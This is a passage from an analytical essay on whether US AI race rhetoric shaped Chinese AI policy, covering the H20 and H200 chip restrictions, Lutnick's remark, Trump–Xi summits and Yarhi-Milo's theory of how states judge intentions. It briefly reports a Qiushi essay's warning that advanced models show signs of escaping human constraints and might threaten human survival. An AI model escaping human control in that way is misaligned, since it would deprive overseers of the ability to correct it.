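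Chinese commentators seem to have objected more to the chip controls proposed in Amodei's essay than to its warning of catastrophe. The previous week, on 10 September, the Global Times had reported as foreign news that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade (translated in Cowhig 2026). Amodei's essay, from the same company, contained a similar warning but also proposed denying China chips, and the newspaper's editorial attacked it as containment. The comparison is imperfect because one text was a news item and the other an editorial about a chief executive.

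Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, summarized Beijing's question: if Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, likewise reported that Beijing saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

Beijing denounced Amodei's proposal to restrict remote access to chips, but it is not known to have answered his essay with any law, budget or trade measure. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures only after the US Commerce Department adopted a similar restriction, two months after the essay.

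### A slogan and a new name

On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". This was race rhetoric from the person with the most power over American policy, but he was mainly answering American critics and announced no new programme or restriction.

Guo's remark about "vicious competition" came the next day and may have been partly aimed at Trump, although the question was about Amodei. Beijing also had a reason to be restrained, because Trump and Xi were due to meet on 24 September. Despite the slogan, they discussed AI at length during the visit, and Axios reported that the United States afterwards announced an official dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents.

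The American account of the visit used "super intelligence" where officials would previously have written "artificial intelligence". On 26 September, twelve days after criticising Amodei's essay, China's foreign ministry said the country took the American position seriously and respected Washington's choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that AI was still advancing and countries could discuss the matter further. Three days later Trump ordered federal agencies to use the new name. The law firm Arnold & Porter noted that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

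Beijing did not treat the word "superintelligence" as a threat, even though Washington was now using it for everything it did in AI. If labels alone provoked China, this one might have done so, because Aschenbrenner uses it for the technology that would let one country dominate the others. The ministry evidently understood that Washington had changed the name but not the programme, or decided that the word was not worth a quarrel immediately after a state visit.

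### What China's own policies aim for

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi called for self-reliance and for AI "strongly oriented toward applications". He wanted the state to coordinate an effort to master core technologies such as advanced chips and basic software. He also asked for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. His priorities matched the shortages that American export controls had caused. The session came five months after the congressional commission's proposal, so it could also have been a reaction to that. However, Xi set no date for AGI, and his published remarks did not call for China to reach it before the United States.

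The "AI Plus" initiative fits the provocation argument even less well, because it began three months before Aschenbrenner's essay. The detailed version came out a month after the American plan, but it set targets for how widely people would use AI, not for how capable the best model should be. A government that expected one breakthrough to decide the future would probably have put more weight on achieving it.

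Neither these two policies nor the global governance plan adopts AGI dominance as a goal. But the State Council's 2017 plan openly aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, and Chinese commentators also use competitive language. In September 2026 Zhou Li wrote for the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club, a Chinese reading society, that all the major countries saw AI as a way to seize the high ground of future development. Zhou described American policy through the government's actions rather than its slogans, citing its backing of Stargate, its discussions about taking stakes of about 5% in leading AI companies, and its reported use of AI to select targets in Iran.

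### A warning in the Party's journal

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI internationally. Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differed from human expectations and even threaten human survival.

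According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also says that some readers may see the language as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean something looser, such as a burst of intelligence.

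The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control, with safety limits that nobody may cross, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The essay supports economic uses of AI and proposes that countries start cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health.

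Qing Yuan also complained about policies, saying that "individual countries" were treating AI as a security matter, imposing round after round of export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. Washington announced its restrictions on remote access to chips the day the essay came out, too late to influence it. When the journal's website reissued part of the essay on 27 November, the excerpt kept the warning about human survival but not the passage on export controls. The excerpt covered only the first of three parts, so the omission was probably not a diplomatic gesture.

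Some of the essay's ideas may have come from the United States, where people had written about intelligence explosions for decades. Chinese newspapers had also reported the Anthropic researchers' fears two months earlier. If American talk influenced *Qiushi*, it increased concern at a senior Chinese publication about losing control of AI, which is nearly the opposite of provoking a race. But China had its own reasons to worry. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported in September that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks, and the head of the Ministry of State Security had called for faster work to manage them.

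### Is China racing to AGI?

People who disagree about the AI race often mean different things by "racing". A company can try to build AGI because it expects to sell it. A government can support that work without caring who finishes first, or it can try to finish first to dominate other states. The evidence is strong for the commercial motive, weaker for government support of this kind, and weakest for governments seeking dominance.

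Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not appear, at least in public, to be talking or acting as though it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Chinese investment also suggests that China is not racing, since its known commitments are a fraction of American spending and much of the money is for spreading AI through the economy. Beijing also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, which a government trying to win a race would be unlikely to do. Both pieces of evidence have limits, because export controls held down Chinese investment and the H20 was a poor chip for training new models.

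The evidence for the opposing case comes mostly from statements by companies. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's destination. In September 2025, Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further and named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. According to the post by jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist describes AI that improves itself as "a very plain idea". The post also gives jacquesthibs's impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, many of them may want human-level AI without expecting it to decide which country rules the world.

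There is also some evidence of official interest. In April 2023 the Politburo said that China should attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI. The phrase is the usual translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Researchers at CSET have argued that parts of the Chinese state support other routes to AGI, including robots that learn from the physical world, which a comparison of data centres would miss. The Politburo's statement predates Aschenbrenner's essay by more than a year. If it started a Chinese race to AGI, none of the six American statements caused that race.

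Developers inside the laboratories feel pressure to race. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer who expected AI to surpass Liu's work within a year. Liu kept going because other companies would build such systems anyway, and wrote, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." Liu also distrusted Anthropic and did not want it to control the most advanced AI. Such rivalry could speed up Chinese AI whether or not the government had decided to race. But Liu was describing competition between companies, and blamed it on what other developers were building.

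Official silence about AGI dominance is weak evidence because a government that wanted it might not say so. Suppose an American analyst puts the probability that China's leaders secretly seek AGI dominance at 0.4. If they do not seek it, their published plans will leave it out 95% of the time. If they do, they may still leave it out 70% of the time, to avoid provoking tighter chip controls. On these invented figures, finding no such goal lowers the analyst's estimate only to about 0.33:

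(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 0.28 / 0.85 ≈ 0.33.

An analyst who remembers how openly China announced its ambitions in 2017 might think that leaders with such a goal would hide it only 30% of the time. The same silence would then lower the estimate to about 0.17. The disagreement is therefore largely about how secretive Beijing has become since American controls began, and reading more published plans will not settle it. Equipment orders, the movement of top researchers into closed projects, or a sudden end to the free release of China's best models would be more informative.

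## The Lutnick remark and China's restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip

In July 2025 the United States agreed to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H20 chip again, but within weeks Chinese regulators told them not to. The Financial Times reported that the regulators acted because Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, had offended some of China's senior leaders in a television interview. This report is the most direct evidence so far that American rhetoric changed Chinese AI policy.

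### From the reversal to the restrictions

On 14 July, three months after Washington blocked sales of the H20 to China, Nvidia announced that it was applying to resume them and that the US government had promised to grant the licences. Lutnick tied the decision to China's exports of rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, according to GDN Online.

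Explaining the policy on CNBC on 15 July, Lutnick said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and that the Chinese were perfectly able to build their own. Quartz quotes him as wanting to stay one step ahead of them "so they keep buying our chips", and to sell them enough "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders* points out that the word "addicted" recalled the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, which many Chinese regard as the start of their country's humiliation by foreign powers.

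Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was in Beijing that week, and industry leaders welcomed him warmly. But by late July, regulators had begun steering companies away from new H20 orders. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that had acted against Micron in 2023, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged features for tracking its chips and switching them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features.

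Washington did not issue the first licences until August, according to a company filing that Capital Brief quotes. That month Nvidia also agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from the sales. So for the first few weeks, Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases that Nvidia could not yet deliver.

### What the Financial Times reported

The newspaper published its explanation on 21 August. Investing.com's *China scrutiny of Nvidia chips sparked by 'insulting' remarks from US official* (2025) attributes the explanation to "people with knowledge of the regulatory action". They said some senior leaders had found Lutnick's comments "insulting", and that three agencies had responded by discouraging purchases.

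According to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, China's internet regulator told the largest technology companies to stop ordering H20s until it had finished a security review. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, asked companies to avoid all Nvidia chips. The industry ministry privately backed the internet regulator. The advice was informal, but a company that ignored the internet regulator risked a large fine.

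Bloomberg also reported that month that officials were pressing companies to stop buying the chip (Fortune, 2025). This supports the account of what the regulators did, but the claim that they acted because of an insult rests on the Financial Times' anonymous sources. It is unclear from their description whether these sources had heard the leaders complain or had learned of it from colleagues. No published Chinese document is known to cite the remark, and the foreign ministry responded to the story with a general comment about not politicising trade and technology.

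People close to the regulators may also have had a reason to emphasise the insult, because blaming Lutnick made the restrictions look like a reaction to American behaviour. That was more convenient during trade talks than admitting to protectionism. Yet Fudzilla's *China turns off Nvidia over loudmouth US trade chief* (2025) quotes one of the newspaper's sources making a more modest claim, that the remark "gives the coalition one more reason to intensify its efforts" to promote Chinese chips. On that account, the campaign was already under way when Lutnick spoke.

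The restrictions had a large effect. In August Nvidia thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the quarter to October if "geopolitical issues" eased. It sold about $50 million. Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said large orders had never materialised because of geopolitics and growing competition in China.

### A friendly act with hostile words

The episode is informative because American words and actions conflicted. In *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*, Miller writes that Washington's decision to lift a restriction "looked like a straightforward win for China", but Lutnick's explanation of it was condescending. A government that responded only to actions would presumably have welcomed the chips, especially since Chinese companies had rushed to buy them before the ban.

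But the reversal mainly helped Chinese companies that bought chips, while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would again face a stronger competitor. Washington was also getting magnets in exchange, and Rhodium Group, a research firm, saw the reversal partly as an admission that China's economic pressure worked. Officials in Beijing could therefore have objected to the sales even without Lutnick's remark.

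The remark was also unusual as race rhetoric because it described a plan to stay ahead of a rival by selling to it.

### Back doors, Huawei and the trade talks

When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, it gave security as its reason, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. It did not mention Lutnick. Representative Bill Foster, for example, wanted chips to report their location, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. On 23 July, eight days before the summons, the White House's AI Action Plan had also recommended exploring location checks. Because the regulator's statement refers to a specific American proposal, it is better evidence of motive than an anonymous account of offence at Lutnick's remark, although the security concern could have been a pretext.

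Security concerns probably explain only part of the response. The planning agency's job is to develop Chinese industry, and it had objected to Nvidia products in general. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the authorities had also ordered state-funded data centres less than 30% complete to remove foreign AI chips or cancel plans to buy them. That order applied whether or not anyone had accused the supplier of building back doors.

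Protecting Chinese chipmakers explains more of China's decision to restrict the H20. The chip was mainly for running finished models (inference), the task for which Huawei's chips came closest to being an adequate substitute. While the American ban was in force, companies had tested chips from Huawei and another Chinese maker, Cambricon, and some had become more willing to use them. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese government had told data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese manufacturers. Xi had already called for self-reliance in AI chips at the Politburo's April study session. In *No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*, Bishop (2025) thought too many people were dismissing that signal.

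Bishop, who writes a newsletter on Chinese politics, thought Lutnick's remark had only strengthened security officials, ministries and companies that already wanted to push Nvidia out. Alibaba and ByteDance preferred Nvidia's chips, but he expected the Party's wishes to matter more than theirs.

Finally, Beijing may have been bargaining. Thorbecke (2025) argued in *Nvidia's China reception is buying time for Huawei* that officials were raising security fears to give Huawei time to catch up and to keep up the pressure in trade talks. The guidance was informal, so regulators could withdraw it without repealing anything, which fits this explanation. One of the Financial Times' sources said the guidance left "some room for future changes", depending on the negotiations.

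Bishop proposed judging China's motive by its response to a more powerful chip that Nvidia was then developing for the Chinese market, based on its newer Blackwell design. If Washington allowed the chip and Chinese companies bought it in bulk, the resistance to the H20 had been a ploy to get something better. If Chinese officials still discouraged purchases, they had settled on replacing Nvidia.

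### How Beijing treated Nvidia's other chips

Washington has still not allowed data centre chips of that generation, but Beijing has had to decide about several others.

| Chip | American position | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Sales allowed again from July 2025 | Told companies informally not to place new orders |
| RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation chip made for China | Within the export limits | Told companies in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering it |
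| H200, much more powerful than the H20 | Sales to approved customers allowed from December 2025 | Decided on each purchase separately, and let in only small numbers |
| RTX Pro 5500, a newer workstation chip | Within the export limits | Asked companies in September 2026 how many they planned to buy |

The September 2025 order, which the Financial Times also reported, came two months after the interview. It is a weak test of the remark's importance, because the planning agency had already warned companies off all Nvidia's products, and the order may only have enforced that warning. Chinese companies had also shown little interest in the RTX Pro 6000D, so giving it up mattered less to them than giving up the H20.

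The H200 is a much better test than the H20. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow its sale to China in return for 25% of the revenue, five weeks after his friendly meeting with Xi in Busan. Chinese companies wanted it for training models, which Chinese chips did less well. But Beijing required its planning agency to approve every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In April 2026 Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any because Beijing had not let companies buy them. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, and Devdiscourse's *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China* reports that the terms of sale had caused disagreements in both countries.

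By May, the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 in August, the first sizable deliveries. The US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but Chinese regulators wanted most of them kept in Hong Kong rather than on the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Deliveries of 10,000 chips to all ten licensed companies would have totaled only a sixth of that number.

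Keeping the chips out was expensive for Chinese companies. On the mainland's unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. On 17 November Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason, so Beijing may not be solely responsible for the halt.

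No new insult is known to have prompted the H200 restrictions. It is also hard to believe that one interview was still keeping hundreds of thousands of badly needed chips out of China sixteen months later. Lutnick repeated part of the insult in April 2026, when he told senators that "we are not selling our best chips to China under any circumstance" (Washington Examiner, *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*, 2026). Four months later Beijing let in the first large batches of H200s.

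By Bishop's test, the evidence favours the view that China's restrictions were a settled policy rather than a ploy. China was offered the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and still declined to buy it in bulk. But the H200 is from an older generation than the chip Bishop had in mind, so Beijing could have been holding out for Blackwell.

China's differing treatment of training and inference more directly supports the explanation that it was protecting its chip industry. The Information, a technology publication, reported in July 2026 that officials would let leading companies buy limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted them to use Chinese processors first for inference. This split fits an effort to protect Huawei, whereas a government worried mainly about back doors would hardly have trusted Nvidia's chips with its best companies' training work.

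Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 complicates this account. In September 2026 the industry ministry asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others for their purchasing plans. The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026) described the request as a sign that the ministry might approve the purchases. By October those two companies and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the cards, worth over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia warned that it might fill only a small part of the orders. If Beijing does let the cards in, the most likely reason is that Chinese factories cannot make enough chips, which has little to do with whether officials still resent Lutnick's remark.

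### The purpose behind the sale

Lutnick's remark may have mattered more for what it disclosed than for its rudeness. Washington might have reopened H20 sales to get magnets, to please Nvidia or to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. China could not tell which from the sales alone, and only the last reason would make cheap chips a threat to its plans. A government that wanted dependence would normally keep quiet about it, since announcing the plan encourages the customer to look elsewhere. A candid statement like Lutnick's can therefore be more informative than an ordinary speech about winning the AI race.

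Suppose a Chinese official thought there was a 50% chance that Washington wanted China to depend on American chips, and that a minister would say so on television 10% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if it were not. Hearing Lutnick's remark would then raise the official's estimate to about 83%. But Lutnick was also defending the sale to Americans who thought it helped China, and "we are getting them addicted" was a good answer to them whether or not it was the real reason. If a minister without such a plan would say it 8% of the time, the estimate would rise only to about 56%.

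The idea behind Lutnick's remark was not new. Huang had long argued that American technology should become the world's standard, which Bishop called "anathema to Xi Jinping". Chinese planners had worried about dependence since well before the chip controls, so many would have already suspected the motive.

What the remark revealed about Washington's motives still explains the later evidence better than the insult does. Friendlier language could have repaired an insult, but officials would still have known why Washington wanted to sell. The remark probably also helped the planning agency and the internet regulator in arguments with the commerce and foreign ministries, which had been more welcoming to Nvidia. They could now quote an American minister to make the case against buying from the company. That could have brought the restrictions forward by weeks or months.

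## What leaders notice and what intelligence agencies notice

Lutnick's remark reportedly offended some Chinese leaders, while different officials had been campaigning for Chinese chips. A government contains many observers who see different evidence and trust different parts of it, so phrases such as "Beijing reacted" hide who reacted and to what. Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* found that political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, while their own intelligence agencies relied mainly on what they could count. If governments judge AI in the same way, race rhetoric that analysts dismiss could still influence the leaders they work for.

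### Three theories of how states judge intentions

Yarhi-Milo studied how officials decide whether an adversary is expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo. She tested her own theory, the selective attention thesis, against two older ones.

| Theory | Evidence that should change an observer's mind | Support among leaders | Support among agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities thesis | Growth or cuts in the adversary's armed forces | Weak | Strong |
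| Behaviour thesis | Costly actions other than arming, such as invading a country, leaving one or signing a binding treaty | Moderate | Weak |
| Selective attention thesis | For leaders, vivid information and whatever fits their own theories; for agencies, whatever they specialise in measuring | Strong | Strong |

Leaders notice "vivid" information, which is concrete, personal and emotionally involving. The main example is a face-to-face meeting. Leaders also filter evidence through their existing beliefs, so a hawk may dismiss a costly concession as a trick. Intelligence agencies have a different bias, because they spend most of their resources tracking weapons, which are hard to hide and easy to present in figures. They then use that expertise to judge intentions too. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, admitted that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what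 is going on inside them".

Her three cases were British judgements of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and American judgements of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term. In each, she checked whether opinions changed when the relevant evidence changed, and whether people gave that evidence as their reason. She took the agencies' views from their joint reports, which in the American cases were the National Intelligence Estimates, the most authoritative kind.

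### Reagan and the intelligence estimates

Reagan still considered the Soviet Union expansionist in early 1987. He began to reconsider that year, after Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range missiles. In 1988 Soviet troops started leaving Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. In Moscow that May, Reagan said his description of the Soviet Union as an evil empire belonged to "another time, another era".

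These were costly actions, as the behaviour thesis predicts, but Reagan also gave reasons that required very little sacrifice from Moscow. He repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev from their four summits, and wrote of a chemistry between them that was close to friendship. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them received exit permits, he counted this among the "real deeds from Moscow".

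In their estimates for the same years, the intelligence agencies explained Gorbachev's concessions as tactics. They thought he wanted a pause in which the West would arm less, because a weak economy was making it harder for the Soviet Union to compete. In late 1987 they still judged that his long-term aims were the traditional Soviet ones. They did not revise this view until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz had changed theirs. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they were still warning of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

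The delay makes sense if the agencies were judging intentions by weapons. American defence officials believed that Soviet forces were still growing and modernising in the late 1980s, and did not see the military balance change until the Soviet Union began carrying out cuts in 1989. The agencies also overestimated Soviet forces, which made Soviet intentions look more hostile.

Shultz said he had little confidence in the agencies' reports on the Soviet Union. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense until late 1987, by contrast never accepted that Soviet aims had changed, and wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan proved they had. The thesis can explain his view in two ways: he had started out more hawkish than Reagan, and he had spent much less time with Soviet leaders.

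### Promises from Hitler and Brezhnev

Reagan's trust in Gorbachev turned out well, but Neville Chamberlain relied on the same kind of evidence in 1938. After meeting Hitler, Chamberlain told the British cabinet that Hitler would not break a promise made to him personally. Some ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence. British military planners used figures but also misjudged Germany. In April 1938 they estimated that, at a steady rate of expansion, the German army would not be ready for war before January 1942.

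Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, did better by taking public statements seriously. In 1934 he urged colleagues to "listen to the Germans themselves", and used Hitler's writings and German speeches and broadcasts as evidence that Hitler meant to expand in eastern Europe. His success is a reason not to dismiss all hostile rhetoric. However, he also cited Germany's past actions and its efforts to militarise society, and he had distrusted Germany from the start.

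Personal contact can also make a hostile act seem worse. Carter had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in June 1979 and believed they understood each other. When Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had invited them, and Carter took the claim as an "insult to his intelligence". Carter's view of Soviet aims changed dramatically, while Cyrus Vance, his secretary of state, saw the invasion as an aberration.

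### How far the thesis can be trusted

In the Reagan case, vivid and costly evidence arrived together. By the end of 1986 Reagan had met Gorbachev twice, at Geneva and Reykjavik, and still had "no illusions" about ultimate Soviet intentions. His opinion changed only after Gorbachev began making costly concessions. A supporter of costly-signal theory could therefore argue that the concessions would have persuaded Reagan anyway, and that the meetings mainly helped him believe them. Yarhi-Milo herself says that personal impressions gave Reagan a context for understanding the costly signals.

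The thesis is also hard to refute. Yarhi-Milo acknowledges that it cannot predict when observers will change their minds, only which of them are likely to do so sooner. Almost any event that changed a leader's mind can look vivid in retrospect. Leaders may exaggerate their own insight when they explain decisions in speeches and memoirs.

The evidence about agencies has other weaknesses. Joint estimates can hide disagreements between agencies. Under Carter, the CIA saw the Soviet Union as opportunistic, while military intelligence saw it as expansionist. An estimate mostly about missiles will naturally use missiles as evidence. In Britain, assessing German politics was the Foreign Office's job, so the military planners' focus on weapons may reflect only a division of labour.

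The most serious limit in applying these findings to AI is that all three cases involve Western democracies judging dictatorships. Yarhi-Milo chose them because the available records from non-democracies were inadequate. Gorbachev worried more about SDI than his scientific advisers did, but this is only weak evidence that the pattern holds outside the West.

González Bustelo's Global Policy review of the longer version of the study was mostly favourable, though she noted that Yarhi-Milo did not consider the conclusions definitive. She also suggested testing whether American leaders judge China's intentions by something other than intelligence estimates of its forces.

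### What American agencies say about Chinese AI

In their 2025 annual threat assessment, American intelligence agencies said that China was seeking to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. That date matches the target in China's 2017 AI plan, so the agencies were evidently paying attention to a declared ambition as well as to hardware. But the assessment also covered China's ability to strike the United States with conventional weapons, disrupt its infrastructure and attack its satellites.

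The 2026 assessment, released on 18 March, gave AI more prominence. It called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor", according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). It also noted that AI was already being used in combat. Critics in The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) thought the assessment understated cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan, so an agency that focuses on capabilities does not always produce the most alarming account.

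The best example of agencies reporting what they are organised to measure is the joint advisory on distillation that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 8 September 2026. Distillation is the copying method that the House committee had suspected DeepSeek of using. The advisory accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax, of systematically extracting capabilities from American models since late 2024. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, it listed which models each company had targeted and how each had disguised its requests. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies allegedly spread millions of requests over many accounts and platforms.

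These agencies can count such requests, as they can count missiles, and investigating computer networks is a large part of their work. They had much less to report about the Chinese government's role. Daily Maverick's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of malicious copying of AI technology* (2026) quotes their judgement that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a weaker claim than saying that the government directed the companies, and the word "likely" makes it more tentative. China's government called the accusations "groundless" the next day, according to Citizen Digital's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026).

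### Trump's meetings with Xi

President Trump met Xi Jinping three times between May and November 2026. Shortly before each meeting, another part of his administration had either accused Chinese AI developers of copying or tightened the chip controls.

| Date | Action by American officials | Meeting between Trump and Xi |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | The White House science office accuses mostly China-based actors of copying American models | |
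| 13–15 May | | Beijing: they discuss possible guardrails for AI |
| 8 September | The NSA, FBI and CISA publish their advisory on distillation | |
| 24–26 September | | Washington: their governments agree on a channel for AI incidents |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts remote access to chips | |
| 19 November | | Shenzhen: they agree that humans should take part in military decisions made with AI |

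Trump's public remarks about these meetings were largely about his relationship with Xi. He spoke of a "truly great friendship" as the September talks opened, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump hails 'great friendship'* (2026). Ng reported that in Shenzhen the two held hands and briefly hugged, and that Trump praised their "very special relationship".

After the September visit, Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the name "Super Intelligence", according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). The White House went further and said the leaders had agreed on the term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American choice. Xi may have been polite, and Trump may have treated that as agreement.

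Trump also talked about capabilities, which the selective attention thesis would not predict of a leader. When reporters asked him in July about Chinese distillation, he stressed America's lead, according to Telangana Today's *US ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026). In August he said the United States was ahead "by a lot". But these boasts about relative strength reveal little about how he judged China's intentions.

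Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, does not fit a simple division between leaders and agencies either. Bessent had just returned from Shenzhen when he announced the agreement on military AI decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he also says that American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He had seen the warmth of the summit firsthand but still described his view of the relationship as "very realistic".

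The contrast between Trump's tone and the agencies' reports is consistent with Yarhi-Milo's thesis, but the public record is weak evidence for it. Presidents often flatter leaders they are negotiating with. Reagan's reasoning is better documented because historians have his private writings and records of his conversations. The April accusation also came from Trump's own White House, and the November chip restrictions from a department he controls. He could have stopped both if his friendship with Xi had changed his view of China as much as Reagan's friendship with Gorbachev changed Reagan's view of the Soviet Union.

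Trump may have been pursuing a deliberate strategy in which officials applied pressure while he offered good relations. The summits may still have restrained American policy. In O'Brien's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, an analyst suggested that Trump might not want to "rock the boat" before going to Beijing in May. If so, the summits affected the timing of American measures, but this would not show that they changed anyone's beliefs.

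### Xi and the Chinese security services

Xi's known statements on AI vary with the audience. In Washington he called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, and in Shenzhen he spoke of the need to "manage differences". To domestic audiences he has called for self-reliance in advanced chips, and in 2023 he accused the United States of leading an effort to contain China. He did not give his impression of Trump in any of these statements, or say whether their meetings had changed his view of American intentions.

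The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, takes a public position on AI close to Xi's. Its head has called for faster work to manage the risks of AI, which fits Xi's appeal for human control. The ministry's affiliated research institute, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, also publishes on foreign policy, but its articles are for outside readers and cannot show what the ministry tells Xi in private or whether he believes it.

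The Chinese military writers who followed American programmes closely also gave great weight to AlphaGo, which was vivid evidence but had nothing to do with American weapons. This partly contradicts the selective attention thesis, though open journal articles are a poor substitute for intelligence assessments.

Outside the security services, Chinese writers drew different conclusions from the same diplomacy. Fudan University (2026) described the May summit as a step towards more practical talks on AI and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and that they expected tighter American controls. Yarhi-Milo's work on prior beliefs would predict this disagreement, but these writers may have had no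 influence on Xi.

### Why the Chinese gap matters most

The argument that race rhetoric is self-fulfilling is usually about American rhetoric provoking China. Testing it properly would require knowing which American statements reached Xi, what his advisers said about them and which ones he remembered when he approved a policy. Yarhi-Milo could ask such questions about Carter because she had his national security adviser's weekly reports and a May 1978 memo by Vance, which the government released to her in July 2007. No comparable papers from inside Xi's government are public. If American records of the 2026 summits take as long to be released as the Vance memo did, the first good ones will appear in about 2055.

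Reading every published Chinese text would not fill this gap. Officials who publicly contradicted Xi would risk their careers, so agreement between his speeches and a ministry's statements is weak evidence of what officials privately think. In the United States, an intelligence assessment and a president's remarks can differ publicly in the same month. American public evidence is also limited, because the published threat assessment is only the unclassified part of what the agencies know.

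The record therefore best supports the predictions about American agencies, at least for the distillation advisory. It is consistent with the prediction about American leaders but does not confirm it. It does not support either prediction for China with any confidence.

### A remark that analysts discount

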